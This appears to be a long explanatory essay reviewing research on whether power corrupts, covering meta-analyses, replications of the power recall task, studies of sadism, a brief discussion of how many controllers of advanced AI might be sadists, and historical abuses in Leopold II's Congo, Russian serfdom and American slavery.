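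The largest meta-analysis, *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (Sabey, Shanklin, Colquitt and Baer, 2025), combined 1,712 effects from 813 samples. The results broadly support the theory, though power was more strongly linked to approach than to reduced inhibition. But the bold behavior the theory predicts includes speaking up at a meeting as well as shouting at a subordinate, so the theory could be right even if power made nobody crueler.

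Zhu and colleagues could check for publication bias because about a third of their estimates were unpublished. The published estimates averaged −0.03 and the unpublished ones −0.16, but the difference was not significant. The other two teams do not mention publication bias in their abstracts, and their averages could be somewhat inflated.

### How all three can be right

Power can increase wrongdoing without reducing helpfulness, because these are different behaviors. A mayor may take bribes and also give generously to the local hospital. Results for helpfulness also depend on how helpful behavior is classified. *The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power* (Wei and Jiao, 2025), a fourth meta-analysis, counted showy generosity as approach behavior but ordinary helping as inhibited behavior. Wei also co-wrote the analysis of unethical behavior. Power was correlated with more of the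 beneficial approach behaviors (0.21) but had no significant correlation with the group that included ordinary helping (−0.07).

Wei and Jiao also grouped aggression and abusive supervision with dishonesty, corruption, competition and excessive corporate investment, as harmful approach behaviors. Across 80 samples, the average correlation between power and these behaviors was 0.11, or 0.19 after they corrected for imprecise measurement. They estimated that the true correlation varies widely between settings, from −0.17 to 0.51 in the middle 80 percent of cases. So in some settings, people with more power probably behave better.

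To check for publication bias, they calculated that it would take 6,971 missing studies with null results to make this link nonsignificant. This offers limited reassurance because the calculation assumes that the missing results average zero, but some may have found the opposite. It also can't show how much smaller the true link might be.

The meta-analyses also differ in where the power came from. Zhu and colleagues used only experiments, while the others also included surveys and other correlational studies, which are open to selection effects. Wei and Jiao's results give some reason to suspect a selection effect. Approach behavior correlated at 0.23 with how powerful people felt but only 0.09 with the position they held. Wei and Jiao think a high position affects behavior largely by making people feel powerful, but feeling powerful may also be a sign of a dominant personality, which Kim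 and Guinote linked to dishonesty.

Selection could therefore account for part of the link between power and unethical behavior. It's also possible that power does corrupt people, but that a few minutes of it in a laboratory is too little to make them less helpful. The results of the meta-analyses are consistent with both possibilities.

### Is status safer than power?

Zhang and Wei's results suggest that respect keeps people honest. In *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status*, Hadar, Simchon and colleagues (2025) found a drawback to respect when they studied good deeds that do nothing for a person's reputation and may damage it. In experiments with 824 people, those in powerful roles were more willing than those in respected roles to help someone or prevent harm when doing so would hurt their reputation. In a sample of 1,135 people, those with higher status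 on Twitter were slower to speak up for others.

Concern about others' approval could explain both findings. An admired doctor has a reputation to lose, which may stop her from falsifying records and from defending an unpopular colleague. A powerful person who cares less about approval is freer to do either.

Hadar and colleagues also had 150 people play a dictator game, in which one person divides money with a stranger who has no say. People who felt more powerful gave away more, even though they were anonymous. That conflicts with the suggestion that powerful people help less when nobody is watching, but this study measured how powerful people felt and did not manipulate it.

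The combination of power and status may matter more than either alone. *Lacking status hinders prosocial behavior among the powerful* reports a survey of 78 American employees and an experiment with 142 people. In both, powerful people helped less if they lacked status, but status made no such difference among people with little power. Both studies were small, but the results resemble Fast and colleagues' finding that people with power but no respect chose more demeaning tasks for their partners.

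### Does the power recall task work?

Many of the experiments in these meta-analyses used the power recall task, which the failed repeat of the e-mail experiment and the inconclusive forehead replications had already cast doubt on. Studies of motor skill allowed a cleaner test. In 2012, Burgmer and Englich reported that people who recalled having power did much better at golf putting and darts, with effects of about d = 0.7. Cusack, Vezenkova and colleagues (2015), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)*, repeated the golf experiment twice, then tested the idea online by having people trace drawings with an inverted cursor. Across 603 people, the effect was d = 0.09, with a 95 percent interval from −0.07 to 0.22.

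The first golf experiment measured putting rather than cruelty, but it revealed a problem with the writing task. Seventy-three students wrote for three minutes, either about having power over someone or about an ordinary encounter from the day before. Raters who didn't know the purpose of the study scored how powerful the writer appeared in each essay, and the averages were 5.43 out of 8 for the essays about power and 1.25 for the others. But when the students rated how much in charge they had felt in the situation they described, the averages were nearly equal, at 3.53 and 3.27 out of 5.

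In the second golf experiment, students who had written about power reported having felt much more in charge (d = 0.77), but they didn't putt significantly better. Adding the original results raised the overall estimate to d = 0.19, so Cusack and colleagues couldn't rule out a modest benefit. But changes in performance did not match differences in how powerful people had felt, which suggests that any benefit came from something else in the task.

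*Replication of Study 1 in "Differentiating Social and Personal Power"*, by Mayiwar and Lai, also tested whether recalling power activates the approach system. The original 2009 experiment, with 113 people, had found that it did, both for power over others and for freedom from others' influence. Mayiwar and Lai used a larger sample and did not find this effect. They again found a difference in stereotyping between the two kinds of power, but neither power group differed significantly from the control group, and the effects were considerably smaller than in 2009.

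In *Social and Personal Power*, members of the original team disagreed with this reading. They argued that the new results "largely support ours" because the two kinds of power again differed in stereotyping and produced similar levels of approach. They blamed the weaker results on an unreliable measure of stereotyping and a change in the instructions. The first explanation is reasonable, since an unreliable measure makes real differences look smaller. The argument about approach is weaker, because the two groups would also have been similar if the task had had no effect.

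A more ambitious defense is that the task works only if the memory comes easily. Someone who struggles to think of a time they had power may conclude that they don't have much. *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power* (Lammers, Dubois and colleagues, 2017) tested this in four online experiments. In one, 146 people said how quickly they would move out if their landlord asked them to. In another, 100 people rated how acceptable it would be to break the speed limit when late for an appointment. Recalling power had no significant overall effect in either. But it increased disobedience to the landlord and tolerance of speeding among people who said the memory had come easily, and tended to reduce both among people who had found it difficult.

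In those experiments, people rated how easy the memory had been to recall only after answering the main question, so their answers could have influenced the rating. The fourth experiment avoided this problem by asking 202 people for either two or eight memories. Among those asked for two, people who recalled having power felt much more confident than people who recalled lacking it (5.26 against 4.09 out of 7). Among those asked for eight, the groups were about equally confident.

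Lammers and colleagues used this result to answer a criticism by Sturm and Antonakis, who had warned that participants might guess what the researchers wanted and act accordingly. If participants were doing that, listing eight memories should have made the purpose more obvious and the effect stronger, but the effect almost disappeared. This argument is good but not decisive, because people who had to produce eight memories may have been too irritated to care what the researchers wanted.

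The theory also doesn't explain the failed replications well. In the three experiments that used the ordinary version of the task, the average rating for how easy it was to remember having power was above 5 out of 7. If most people find it easy, the task should usually work. Even the successful results concerned confidence, a dispute over a flat and driving too fast, and nobody in these experiments could hurt anyone.

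### The wider trouble with priming

Psychologists often treat the recall task as a form of priming, in which bringing an idea to mind changes what people do next. Much of the research on social priming has replicated poorly. One well-known experiment found that people answered more trivia questions correctly after encountering the word "professor" than after encountering "soccer hooligans". *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024) covers 70 close replications of 49 social priming findings. Of the 18 replications that involved one of the original researchers, 12 succeeded. None of the 52 by independent teams did, and their average effect was d = 0.002.

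Mac Giolla and colleagues acknowledge a rival meta-analysis by Dai and others, which still found a priming effect after correcting for bias. They reply that no correction is perfect and that large replications are more trustworthy. But they examined subtle cues, whereas in the recall task people deliberately describe an important experience, sometimes at length. It would be unfair to reject that task just because other kinds of priming failed.

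The difference between original and independent teams is still a reason for caution, because a fairly small circle of researchers produced many of the best-known power experiments. But even without the recall task, the evidence wouldn't support the claim that power makes people less helpful. Zhu and colleagues found an average effect of −0.03 in experiments that used recall and similar tasks, and −0.10 in those that assigned people roles or control over others. Neither average differed significantly from zero.

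### Small averages and rare extremes

A small average effect could still matter if it made dangerous people much more common. Suppose callousness follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, and power makes everyone more callous by the same amount. We can then calculate how many people would exceed a very high threshold, three standard deviations above the original average.

| Shift in everyone's score | Share above the threshold | People per million |
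|---|---|---|
| None | 0.135% | 1,350 |
| d = 0.2 | 0.26% | 2,600 |
| d = 0.5 | 0.62% | 6,200 |

The smaller shift, which most people would never notice in a colleague, nearly doubles the number of extreme cases. Wei and Jiao's uncorrected correlation of 0.11 corresponds to a shift of about that size. In a prison service with 10,000 guards, about 26 would be above the threshold instead of 13 or 14. For one ruler picked at random, the chance would rise from about 1 in 740 to 1 in 390, which is a large relative increase but still a very small chance.

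Power probably doesn't affect everyone equally. *Sexual Aggression When Power Is New* reports that having power over an attractive woman increased harassment among men who usually had little power, but not among men who were used to it. Average behavior can also worsen without the worst people getting any worse. In Bendahan's experiments, many leaders who had endorsed a fair division ended up taking money, but a leader who always chose the most selfish option could not become more selfish.

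If power releases dispositions, the average may stay the same while the differences between people grow. An increase of 20 percent in the standard deviation would put 0.62 percent of people above the threshold, the same share as if everyone had shifted by d = 0.5. An experiment that compared only the averages would wrongly find no effect of power. To detect the change, researchers would have to compare how widely the two groups varied, and they would need very large samples to learn much about the extremes. We also do not know whether the bell curve describes people that far from the average, because hardly any experiment has enough participants to check.

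### What nobody has pooled

There appears to be no meta-analysis of whether power makes people cruel. Existing meta-analyses include aggression and abusive supervision, but average them with other behaviors, such as cheating or risk-taking. Nobody seems to have pooled studies of how power affects pleasure in others' pain or whether it makes people more vengeful.

There is very little evidence on serious cruelty to pool, because ethical rules rightly prevent researchers from letting participants do serious harm. A meta-analysis would have to rely on mild electric shocks, embarrassing tasks and questionnaires. Adding thousands of participants to such experiments would make the averages more precise, but would reveal little about what people do when they can have someone tortured.

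## Sadism, and whether people who have it reach power

A sadistic ruler might keep hurting people after it stopped being useful to him. To estimate how likely such a ruler is, we need to know how many people enjoy others' suffering, whether power makes more people enjoy it, and whether people who already enjoy it are more likely to gain power.

### Asking people if they enjoy cruelty

Most research on sadism relies on questionnaires in which people rate how strongly they agree with statements such as "Hurting people is exciting", from the Short Sadistic Impulse Scale, or "I enjoy hurting people", from the Varieties of Sadistic Tendencies. In *A Test of Three Sadism Measures*, 443 people filled in these two questionnaires and a third. All three were reliable, meaning that people answered the items within each one consistently, but this doesn't show that they measure sadism.

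Lucy Foulkes argues in her review *Sadism* (2019) that most of the questionnaires contain at least one doubtful item. "Sometimes I get so angry I want to hurt people" is mainly about temper, and almost anyone could truthfully agree with "I know how to hurt someone with words alone". Buhler, in *Understanding Sadism* (2025), objects to "I have humiliated others to keep them in line", since a strict sergeant might agree with it without having enjoyed the humiliation. Yet he counts the statement about anger as solid evidence of sadism, partly because he defines sadism as wanting others to suffer for its own sake, even without pleasure, which includes some people who only want revenge.

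Researchers also disagree about whether a desire to dominate people is part of sadism. One questionnaire has a separate set of items on subjugating others. Foulkes prefers to define sadism by pleasure alone, although she admits that people who hurt others to feel powerful may do so because they enjoy that feeling. If a questionnaire counts the desire to dominate as sadism, people who score high on it will tend to want power by definition, and their scores will reveal little about whether people who enjoy others' pain want power.

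*Disentangling Counter‐Empathy* tests whether a standard questionnaire identifies people who enjoy harm. About 380 people read short stories about someone being hurt emotionally. Their questionnaire scores correlated at 0.37 with their willingness to do something similar, but at only 0.13 with how good the stories made them feel. When the researchers adjusted for a new measure, which they called affective sadism, the questionnaire no longer predicted good feelings. It did better with stories about other kinds of harm, predicting pleasure about as well as the new measure did. So some people who score high for sadism may be willing to hurt others without particularly enjoying it.

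### Grinding bugs and blasting noise

Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013), in *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism*, tested whether people who score high on sadism also behave cruelly. In their first experiment, 71 psychology students chose one of four unpleasant jobs: killing bugs, helping the experimenter kill bugs, cleaning dirty toilets or enduring pain from ice water. Those who chose to kill bugs got a modified coffee grinder and three live pill bugs in cups labeled Muffin, Ike and Tootsie, and had to drop the bugs into the grinder and grind them up. The grinder made a crunching sound, but a hidden barrier kept the bugs away from the blades.

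Nineteen students chose to kill the bugs and another 19 chose to help kill them. The killers had the highest average sadism score. Students who scored one standard deviation higher had roughly twice the odds of choosing to kill, after the researchers adjusted for the other dark traits, sex and fear of bugs. But the estimate was very imprecise, and without the adjustments for sex and fear of bugs, the link was not statistically significant (p = 0.10).

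The choice is also hard to interpret. The researchers offered no pleasant or neutral job because most students would have taken it, so a student who chose the grinder may just have minded it less than the toilets or the ice water. Students' feelings afterwards are more informative. Students with high sadism scores reported much more pleasure if they had ground up bugs than if they hadn't, while those with low scores reported similar pleasure either way. However, students had chosen their own jobs, and part of the gap arose because high scorers who avoided the bugs reported unusually little pleasure.

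In the second experiment, 71 students competed against an opponent to press a button first. The winner of each round could blast the loser with noise for up to five seconds. The opponent was fictitious and always set the noise to zero, so the students had nothing to retaliate for. When blasting took no extra work, students who scored higher on sadism used stronger blasts (a correlation of 0.57), and so did those who scored higher on psychopathy (0.62). Other students could blast their opponent only if they first counted how often a particular letter appeared in several paragraphs of nonsense text. Sadism correlated at 0.40 with how often they did this tedious work, and none of the other dark traits correlated significantly with it.

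Buckels and colleagues concluded that only sadists would work to hurt an innocent person, but their data don't justify such a strong claim. After they adjusted for sex and the other dark traits, the link with sadism fell just short of significance (p = 0.08), and that analysis seems to have included only about 27 of the 39 students in the group. Psychopathy's correlation with working to hurt someone was 0.22, and in such a small sample the difference from sadism's 0.40 could easily be due to chance. Rulers can order harm with almost no effort, so the condition in which students could blast an opponent with noise without working for it may be more relevant to them. In that condition, psychopathy predicted harsh treatment about as well as sadism did.

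*Sadism and Aggressive Behavior* (Chester, DeWall and Enjaian, 2019) had a much larger sample, with 2,255 people across eight studies. Participants chose, for example, how much loud noise to play to someone or how much hot sauce to feed a person who hated spicy food. People with higher sadism scores were more aggressive, both toward people who had provoked them and toward people who had done nothing. They also said they felt more pleasure while being aggressive.

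David Chester describes the most revealing of these studies in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP). The researchers told half the participants that their noise had given the other person a painful migraine, and told the rest that it had only been a little annoying. High scorers enjoyed themselves more than other people did if they believed the victim had suffered, but less if they thought the noise had been harmless. This is good evidence that they wanted the suffering itself, because the excitement of winning or of making a loud noise would be hard put to explain the difference.

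The pleasure didn't last, and high scorers soon felt sadder and angrier. Chester compares this to a hangover and suggests that sadists may seek another victim to feel better. But a bad mood could also put people off hurting someone again, and measurements taken shortly after one act can't show which is more common. The difference would matter a lot for a ruler who could find a new victim every day.

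All these experiments relied on people to say what they enjoyed. In *Examining motivational profiles in the dark personality tetrad*, researchers instead offered people points for approaching unpleasant images. People with higher sadism scores approached them for fewer points, as if they found the images less off-putting or even attractive. But *Sadism and Personality Disorders* warns that people who score high on sadism questionnaires don't always behave like sadists. The review also describes an experiment in which researchers made some participants dislike bugs, and those participants killed more bugs but did not enjoy it more. So we can't tell how much someone enjoys cruelty just from how much harm they do.

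### How common sadism is

According to *Sadism and Personality Disorders*, about 7 percent of people in student samples report everyday sadism, though others may be unwilling to admit it. Experiments that measure changes in people's feelings give higher figures. *New psychology study shows how a dark trait predicts a disturbing kind of pleasure* (Dolan, 2025) describes research in which 11 percent of participants reported more pleasure after grinding bugs and 20 percent after blasting someone with noise. Some of them may just have been relieved the task was over, or pleased to have won.

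More than 37,000 people in over 30 countries have answered Morten Moshagen and colleagues' short questionnaire on dark traits. Almost 17 percent agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if they had to go to hell with them. Many of them may have been thinking of revenge on someone who had wronged them, and those people might be horrified at the idea of hurting a stranger.

Psychiatric diagnoses don't give a clear answer either. In the 1980s, American psychiatrists proposed a diagnosis of sadistic personality disorder but later dropped it. *Results of a survey of forensic psychiatrists* reports that about half of the 279 psychiatrists who replied had examined a person who met the criteria. Those psychiatrists estimated that 4 percent of the people they had seen in the past year would have qualified. But they mostly see people in legal trouble, so this isn't an estimate for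 the general population. A patient could also apparently qualify without taking pleasure in cruelty. *Sadistic Personality Disorder and Comorbid Mental Illness in Adolescent Psychiatric Inpatients* calls for research on how requiring pleasure would affect the diagnosis.

Outside criminal samples, sadistic sexual behavior usually happens between consenting partners, so it is a poor guide to how someone would treat prisoners. Foulkes cites a survey in which 5.5 percent of 1,040 adults said they had tried such behavior at least once.

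Sadism is a matter of degree, so any estimate of how many people are sadistic depends on where researchers set the cut-off. If scores followed a bell curve, a cut-off 1.5 standard deviations above the average would label about 7 percent of people sadistic, while a cut-off of 2.3 would label about 1 percent. The 7 percent might include some people who enjoy embarrassing a colleague at a party but would be sickened by real violence, and a few who would enjoy torture. Existing estimates don't show how many people belong to that last group.

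### Whether power can create sadism

No published experiment seems to have tested whether giving people power makes them enjoy others' suffering. Van Kleef and colleagues and Ma and colleagues studied empathy. Students in Fast and colleagues' experiment assigned humiliating tasks, but we can't tell from this whether they enjoyed doing so.

Researchers could run such an experiment on a small scale by randomly giving some participants control over a partner and letting everyone deliver the same mild noise. They could then tell half of each group that the noise had been painful and ask everyone how much they had enjoyed delivering it. If power created sadism, the powerful group should report more enjoyment when told that the noise had hurt.

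Seeing injuries may also increase sadism, at least briefly. *Viewing images of injuries can enhance people's sadistic tendencies* (Reynolds, 2020) reports an experiment in which 322 people filled in a sadism questionnaire immediately before and after looking at pictures of hands. One group saw injured hands and the other saw similar pictures without injuries. People who had seen injuries scored higher on the second questionnaire. The difference was tiny among those who started with low scores and much larger among those who started with high ones. The experiment didn't test how long the effect lasted or whether it changed anyone's behavior.

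People may also come to enjoy cruelty through practice. *Sadism and Personality Disorders* describes a study in which researchers told people to start by grinding up either one bug or five. Those who started with five felt better afterwards. If people can get used to killing and then begin to enjoy it, a ruler could become sadistic through what he did with his power, even if having power didn't by itself make him so.

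*Combat high or traumatic stress* reports on 95 fighters with long experience of violence. Of these, 46 (48 percent) said it had been exciting to make an opponent really suffer, and 22 said they had got used to cruelty. Only nine said they had harmed others just because they wanted to. Nobody had measured how the fighters felt about violence before they fought, and some may have joined because they already liked it. Still, 48 percent is so far above the usual estimates for students that combat probably brings out a pleasure many people would never discover in ordinary life.

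### Power and the dispositions people already have

Power might also let sadists do what they already want to do. Researchers have tested this effect with selfishness and cheating, but not with sadism.

In 2001, Serena Chen, Annette Lee-Chai and John Bargh ran the experiment that Guinote describes. Students sat either in a professor's chair behind a desk or in the visitor's chair in front of it, then chose which tasks to do themselves and which to leave for someone else. Power made people who keep track of favors more selfish and people who attend to others' needs more generous.

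Katherine DeCelles and her colleagues found something similar in 2012. They measured moral identity, which is how important being a moral person is to someone's sense of self. In one study, participants could take points from a shared pool to improve their chances in a lottery, at the risk of emptying it for everyone. Recalling a time when they had power led people with a weak moral identity to take more points and people with a strong one to take fewer.

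Lamprinakos and colleagues (2024) went further by creating the dispositions in the experiment. According to SPSP, they asked people to list either positive or negative thoughts about cheating and then gave them the power recall task. In one experiment, students said how likely they were to be unfaithful to their partners. In the other, online workers could earn up to $4 by exaggerating how many problems they had solved. In both, power increased cheating, or the stated likelihood of it, among people who had listed positive thoughts and reduced it among those who had listed negative ones. Lamprinakos and colleagues think power makes people more confident in their thoughts, whether positive or negative.

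This suggests power may strengthen recent ideas as well as lasting traits. If a few minutes of listing arguments for cheating can change how power affects someone, then a ruler's advisers may matter as much as his personality. A ruler who heard every day that his enemies deserved to suffer might become more certain of it than an ordinary person who heard the same thing.

These three teams found that power had opposite effects on different people, which fits the release explanation well. However, two of them used the power recall task, whose replication record is doubtful, and in Bendahan's experiments power made honest leaders more selfish too. The experiments also involved only chores, points, infidelity and small sums of money. People who would like to hurt someone may have much stronger inhibitions to overcome than people who want to take extra money.

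Power might matter for sadism mainly because it removes the risks of acting on it. An ordinary person who enjoys hurting people could lose friends, be fired or go to prison if he did it openly, and many sadists probably restrain themselves most of the time for that reason. Someone who could never be punished would no longer have that reason to hold back, even if power didn't change his desires.

### Do cruel people rise?

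Nobody appears to have measured sadism in a large group of young people and then followed their careers, so the evidence on whether sadistic people are more likely to reach power comes from studies of related traits. Some findings suggest that sadism itself would be a handicap. Foulkes cites a study of conversations in which people high in sadism made worse first impressions, even after adjusting for the other dark traits. In the noise experiment by Buckels and colleagues, students with higher sadism scores were also less conscientious, and conscientious people tend to do better at work.

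Anderson and colleagues found that selfish and combative students gained no extra power at work. Their aggression helped them get ahead, but they were also less generous and cooperative, which held them back about as much. It is reassuring that being disagreeable gave them no advantage, but they did no worse than others either, which is less reassuring about how well employers screen people.

In a 2019 meta-analysis of 92 samples, Karen Landay, Peter Harms and Marcus Credé found that people with more psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders, with a correlation of about 0.07, and slightly less effective as leaders. Men with these tendencies had a small advantage in becoming leaders, but women had almost none. In questionnaire studies of the general public, sadism and psychopathy have a correlation of about 0.58. If sadism were connected to leadership only through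 psychopathy, its correlation with becoming a leader would be negligible, at about 0.04.

Other evidence suggests stronger selection. Sanz-García and colleagues estimated in 2021 that 4.5 percent of adults are psychopathic, compared with 12.9 percent of people in samples from certain occupations, including managers and executives. The odds of psychopathy were therefore about three times as high in those samples. But estimates vary widely with the test used, and the estimate for the general population was only 1.2 percent with a stricter test that emphasizes criminal behavior. Candidates for German state parliaments also scored 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than German students on a five-point scale of general dark traits. This comparison is rough, because the candidates answered only six questions and the students took part in a different study.

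Findings about managers and candidates may not apply well to dictators, who often gain power much more violently. In 2020, Alessandro Nai and Emre Toros compared autocratic leaders with other politicians, using personality ratings from experts on each country's politics. The experts rated autocrats as less agreeable and higher in psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism, but they did not rate sadism.

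It's difficult to know how much these ratings reveal about character. The experts generally hadn't met the leaders and had to judge them by their public behavior, which many strongmen deliberately make intimidating. They also knew which leaders had jailed journalists or attacked the courts. An expert who calls such a leader callous may just be describing how he governs, in which case we should expect autocrats to score badly. Experts' own politics can also influence their ratings. Because the experts rated people who were already prominent, even accurate ratings couldn't show whether cruel people had risen to power or power had made them worse.

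### How many controllers would be sadists?

In January 2025, two commenters on an online forum about AI risk discussed how many people could be trusted with absolute power over the world, exercised through obedient AI far more capable than any human. One guessed that empathy outweighs sadism in 99 percent of people, and in about 95 percent of those who control advanced AI projects. The other took this to mean that roughly 90 to 98 percent of people could be trusted with such power, and was bewildered that the estimate was so high.

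The second commenter thought that more than half of people are already sadistic, narcissistic, psychopathic or spiteful, or would be corrupted by that much power, and that more than half of the rest would cause a catastrophe despite good intentions. Those guesses imply that fewer than a quarter of people could be trusted. The commenter also estimated that about 4 percent of people are sadistic, and that the odds of having certain bad traits might be about five times higher among people who end up in charge of advanced AI.

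If 4 percent of people are sadistic, there are 4 sadists for every 96 other people. A fivefold increase in those odds would give 20 for every 96, so sadists would make up 20 out of 116 controllers, or about 17 percent. If only 1 percent of people are sadistic, the odds would rise from 1 per 99 to 5 per 99, and about 5 percent of controllers would be sadists. The table also shows results for weaker selection and for selection against sadists.

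| Sadists in the population | Odds halved | Odds 1.4 times higher | Odds 5 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 1.4% | 4.8% |
| 4% | 2.0% | 5.5% | 17.2% |
| 7% | 3.6% | 9.5% | 27.3% |

The middle column roughly matches the link that Landay and her coauthors found for psychopathy. If a trait follows a bell curve and a study includes equal numbers of leaders and other people, a correlation of 0.07 means that leaders score about 0.14 standard deviations higher. Their odds of being in the top 4 percent would then be about 1.4 times as high. For those odds to be five times as high, leaders would have to score about 0.8 standard deviations higher, a very large difference. It could build up over a long career if each of about six promotions favored the trait as much as the average study suggests. But we can't infer from these studies whom a seizure of power with AI would favor.

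The commenter who suggested the fivefold increase meant it for psychopathy, narcissism and acquired traits such as cynicism, and was unsure whether it applied to sadism. The other commenter doubted that sadists were more likely to gain power and hoped they were less likely to, except in dictatorships. Nobody has tracked sadists' careers, so either could be right, and the 17 percent figure is best treated as an illustration.

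A small group that took control together would be more likely than a single ruler to include at least one sadist. If each of five members independently had a 17 percent chance of being a sadist, the chance that the group included at least one would be about 61 percent. With a 5 percent chance each, it would be about 23 percent. The other four might restrain that person, or they might tolerate the cruelty to keep the group together. "Sadist" here only means someone who scores above a cut-off on a questionnaire. Many such people might want nothing worse than to humiliate their rivals, so the chance of a controller who wanted to torture people would be lower than any of these figures, though nobody has measured how much lower.

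## Rulers and masters in history

Kings, landlords and slaveholders did harm that no experimenter could allow, some of them for decades. But nobody gave them power at random, and few wrote down why they used it as they did, so historians have to infer from the harm itself whether it came from greed, fear, ideology, pleasure or error. Rulers who cause a famine through ignorance may wish nobody ill, but their error becomes callousness if they hear of the famine and keep exporting grain because something else matters more to them.

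### Leopold II in the Congo

In 1889, Leopold II supported a Belgian law that barred children under 12 from working and limited older children to 12 hours a day. Bueno de Mesquita points out that Leopold's men were already committing atrocities in the Congo by then.

Much of the violence there was meant to force people to collect rubber. Lowes and Montero (2021), in *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule*, describe how this worked in two large areas where Leopold gave a monopoly in 1892 to private companies in which he was a majority stakeholder. The companies' European agents counted the men in each village and demanded about four kilograms of dried rubber from each man every two weeks. In one district, men spent around ten days out of every fourteen in the forest looking for it. The agents earned more when more rubber came in. They used armed sentries from other parts of the Congo, who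 were more willing to hurt the villagers. If a man fell short, the sentries might whip him, hold his family hostage or kill him.

The companies required soldiers to produce a human hand for every bullet they used, to stop them wasting ammunition. Bueno de Mesquita adds that soldiers earned rewards for killing supposed rebels, so they began mutilating people to increase their count. The cruelty closely followed these incentives, and most of the people responding to them had probably never met Leopold.

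An estimated 10 million people, about half the population, died in the Congo between 1880 and 1920, although historians dispute the figure. Hunger and disease contributed to the toll, because men who were out collecting rubber couldn't tend their fields. *The Crime of the Congo* (2023) describes a continuing argument over whether this was genocide. The argument began in 1998, when the writer Adam Hochschild judged that the deaths were of genocidal proportions but not, strictly speaking, genocide. The question is difficult partly because genocide requires an intent to destroy a group, and Leopold wanted the Congolese alive and working. Hochschild quotes a callous but hardly sadistic remark attributed to Leopold, that cutting off hands was idiotic because hands were the one thing he needed in the Congo.

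Some of his men may have enjoyed what they did. An officer named Léon Rom reportedly decorated the edge of his flower bed with more than twenty human heads. A witness told investigators that sentries had cut off his mother's hands while she was alive and beheaded her two days later. Neither case proves sadism, because terror helped to enforce the rubber quotas, but it's hard to see how prolonging her suffering would have helped to collect more rubber.

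Roes (2010), in *Towards a History of Mass Violence in the Etat Indépendant du Congo*, objects to explaining the violence by Leopold's character. Slave and ivory traders had already brought war to much of the region, and the colonial state copied their methods. Its armies carried few supplies and lived by plundering villages. A treaty prevented the state from taxing imports, so it was desperate for revenue. Like other poor colonies nearby, it handed land to private companies. Roes also thinks Leopold wanted the money more for imperial projects, such as expeditions to the Nile, than for personal luxury.

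Differences between Belgium and the Congo weaken the comparison of Leopold's rule in each. The Congo had a different economy and an ongoing war, and Leopold never set foot there. Comparing Leopold with Mobutu has a similar weakness. Both relied on few backers, yet Bueno de Mesquita holds Leopold responsible for millions of deaths and Mobutu for hundreds of thousands. Mobutu could get his money from copper and foreign aid, while Leopold needed millions of people to gather rubber. So a lack of restraint may have made mass killing possible, while the need for forced labor did more to determine its scale.

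Leopold's staff may have destroyed better evidence of what he knew and wanted. Understanding Slavery's *Colonisation and changes to Africa* reports that they spent eight days in 1908 burning the Congo state's archives in Brussels.

### Russian serf-owners

Until 1861, Russian nobles owned serfs, peasants whom they could sell, flog or send to Siberia. The law didn't allow owners to kill them, but serfs had little means of enforcing it. In 1767, Catherine the Great made it a crime for them even to petition her against their owners.

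The best-known abuser was Darya Saltykova, a widow with about 600 serfs. In the late 1750s she began beating her servants, most of them women, and having her grooms whip them, often because she thought they had washed a floor or some linen badly. Many died. Serfs complained to the authorities 21 times, and officials sent the complainants back to her. In 1762, two men, one of whom had lost three wives to Saltykova, got a petition to Catherine, who had just taken the throne.

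The investigation took another six years. In 1768, the authorities found Saltykova guilty of killing 38 serfs. They displayed her on a scaffold in Moscow for an hour and then imprisoned her until her death in 1801. She had killed with impunity for about six years, and the killings ended only because two serfs reached somebody more powerful than she was.

Greed doesn't explain her behavior, since a dead maid was a financial loss. It looks like sadism, but it could have been uncontrolled rage, and there is no reliable record of what she felt. She also depended on other people to carry out her plans. When she sent two servants to blow up a former lover's house, they lost their nerve, and he survived.

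We can't infer from Saltykova's fame how common such owners were. By 1858, about 100,000 nobles owned serfs. If one in 10,000 resembled her, there would have been about ten. There would have been about 200 if the rate was one in 500, and most could have escaped notice because their serfs weren't allowed to petition the crown. We can't tell from the known cases which estimate is closer. But many nobles inherited their serfs, so they hadn't gained power by being ruthless. If near-total power usually turned people into killers, even weak courts would have struggled to ignore so many deaths.

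Ordinary punishment probably caused much more suffering than the sadists did. In *Serfdom and Social Control in Russia* (1986), Steven Hoch studied one large estate's records from the 1820s. Overseers there flogged about four fifths of the adult male workers at least once within two years. The owners were usually absent, so they got no pleasure from watching. They wanted income, and flogging kept the peasants at work and in order. Treating serfs better would have required some sacrifice from the nobles, and most preferred not to make it.

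### American slaveholders

A few American slaveholders kept written records of punishment. Bennet Barrow, a cotton planter in Louisiana, listed the whippings on his plantation in the early 1840s. In *Time on the Cross* (1974), the economists Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman counted 160 of them over two years. They estimated that Barrow owned about 200 slaves, of whom about 120 worked in the fields, and calculated an average of 0.7 whippings per worker per year. About half the workers were not whipped at all. Fogel and Engerman concluded that planters relied on rewards as well as force.

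The historian Herbert Gutman attacked this calculation in *Slavery and the Numbers Game* (1975). Barrow owned only about 129 slaves at the time, which alone would raise the average to about 1.1. The list also left out occasions when Barrow whipped the whole workforce. And an average per worker doesn't show how often people saw someone whipped, which on these figures was every four or five days. Gutman noted that the average black American in the 1890s was very unlikely to be lynched in any given year, yet nobody would infer that lynching didn't matter. Violence can control a whole population even if few people suffer it, because the others know it could happen to them.

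One plantation can't represent the whole South, and Barrow may have been harsher or milder than his neighbors, but his diary gives some evidence of his motives. He often whipped people for picking too little cotton or picking it carelessly. He also mentioned a "general Whiping frollick", which sounds as if he enjoyed it, although people then used "frolic" for all kinds of group occasions and he may have meant it as a grim joke.

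Historians disagree about how much whipping contributed to profits. American cotton pickers became about four times as productive between 1801 and 1862. In *The Half Has Never Been Told* (2014), Edward Baptist attributes the increase to individual quotas backed by torture, much like the system in the Congo. The economic historians Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode attribute it mainly to new varieties of cotton that were easier to pick. Even if they are right, profit could still have been the planters' motive for whipping people, because they only had to believe that it worked.

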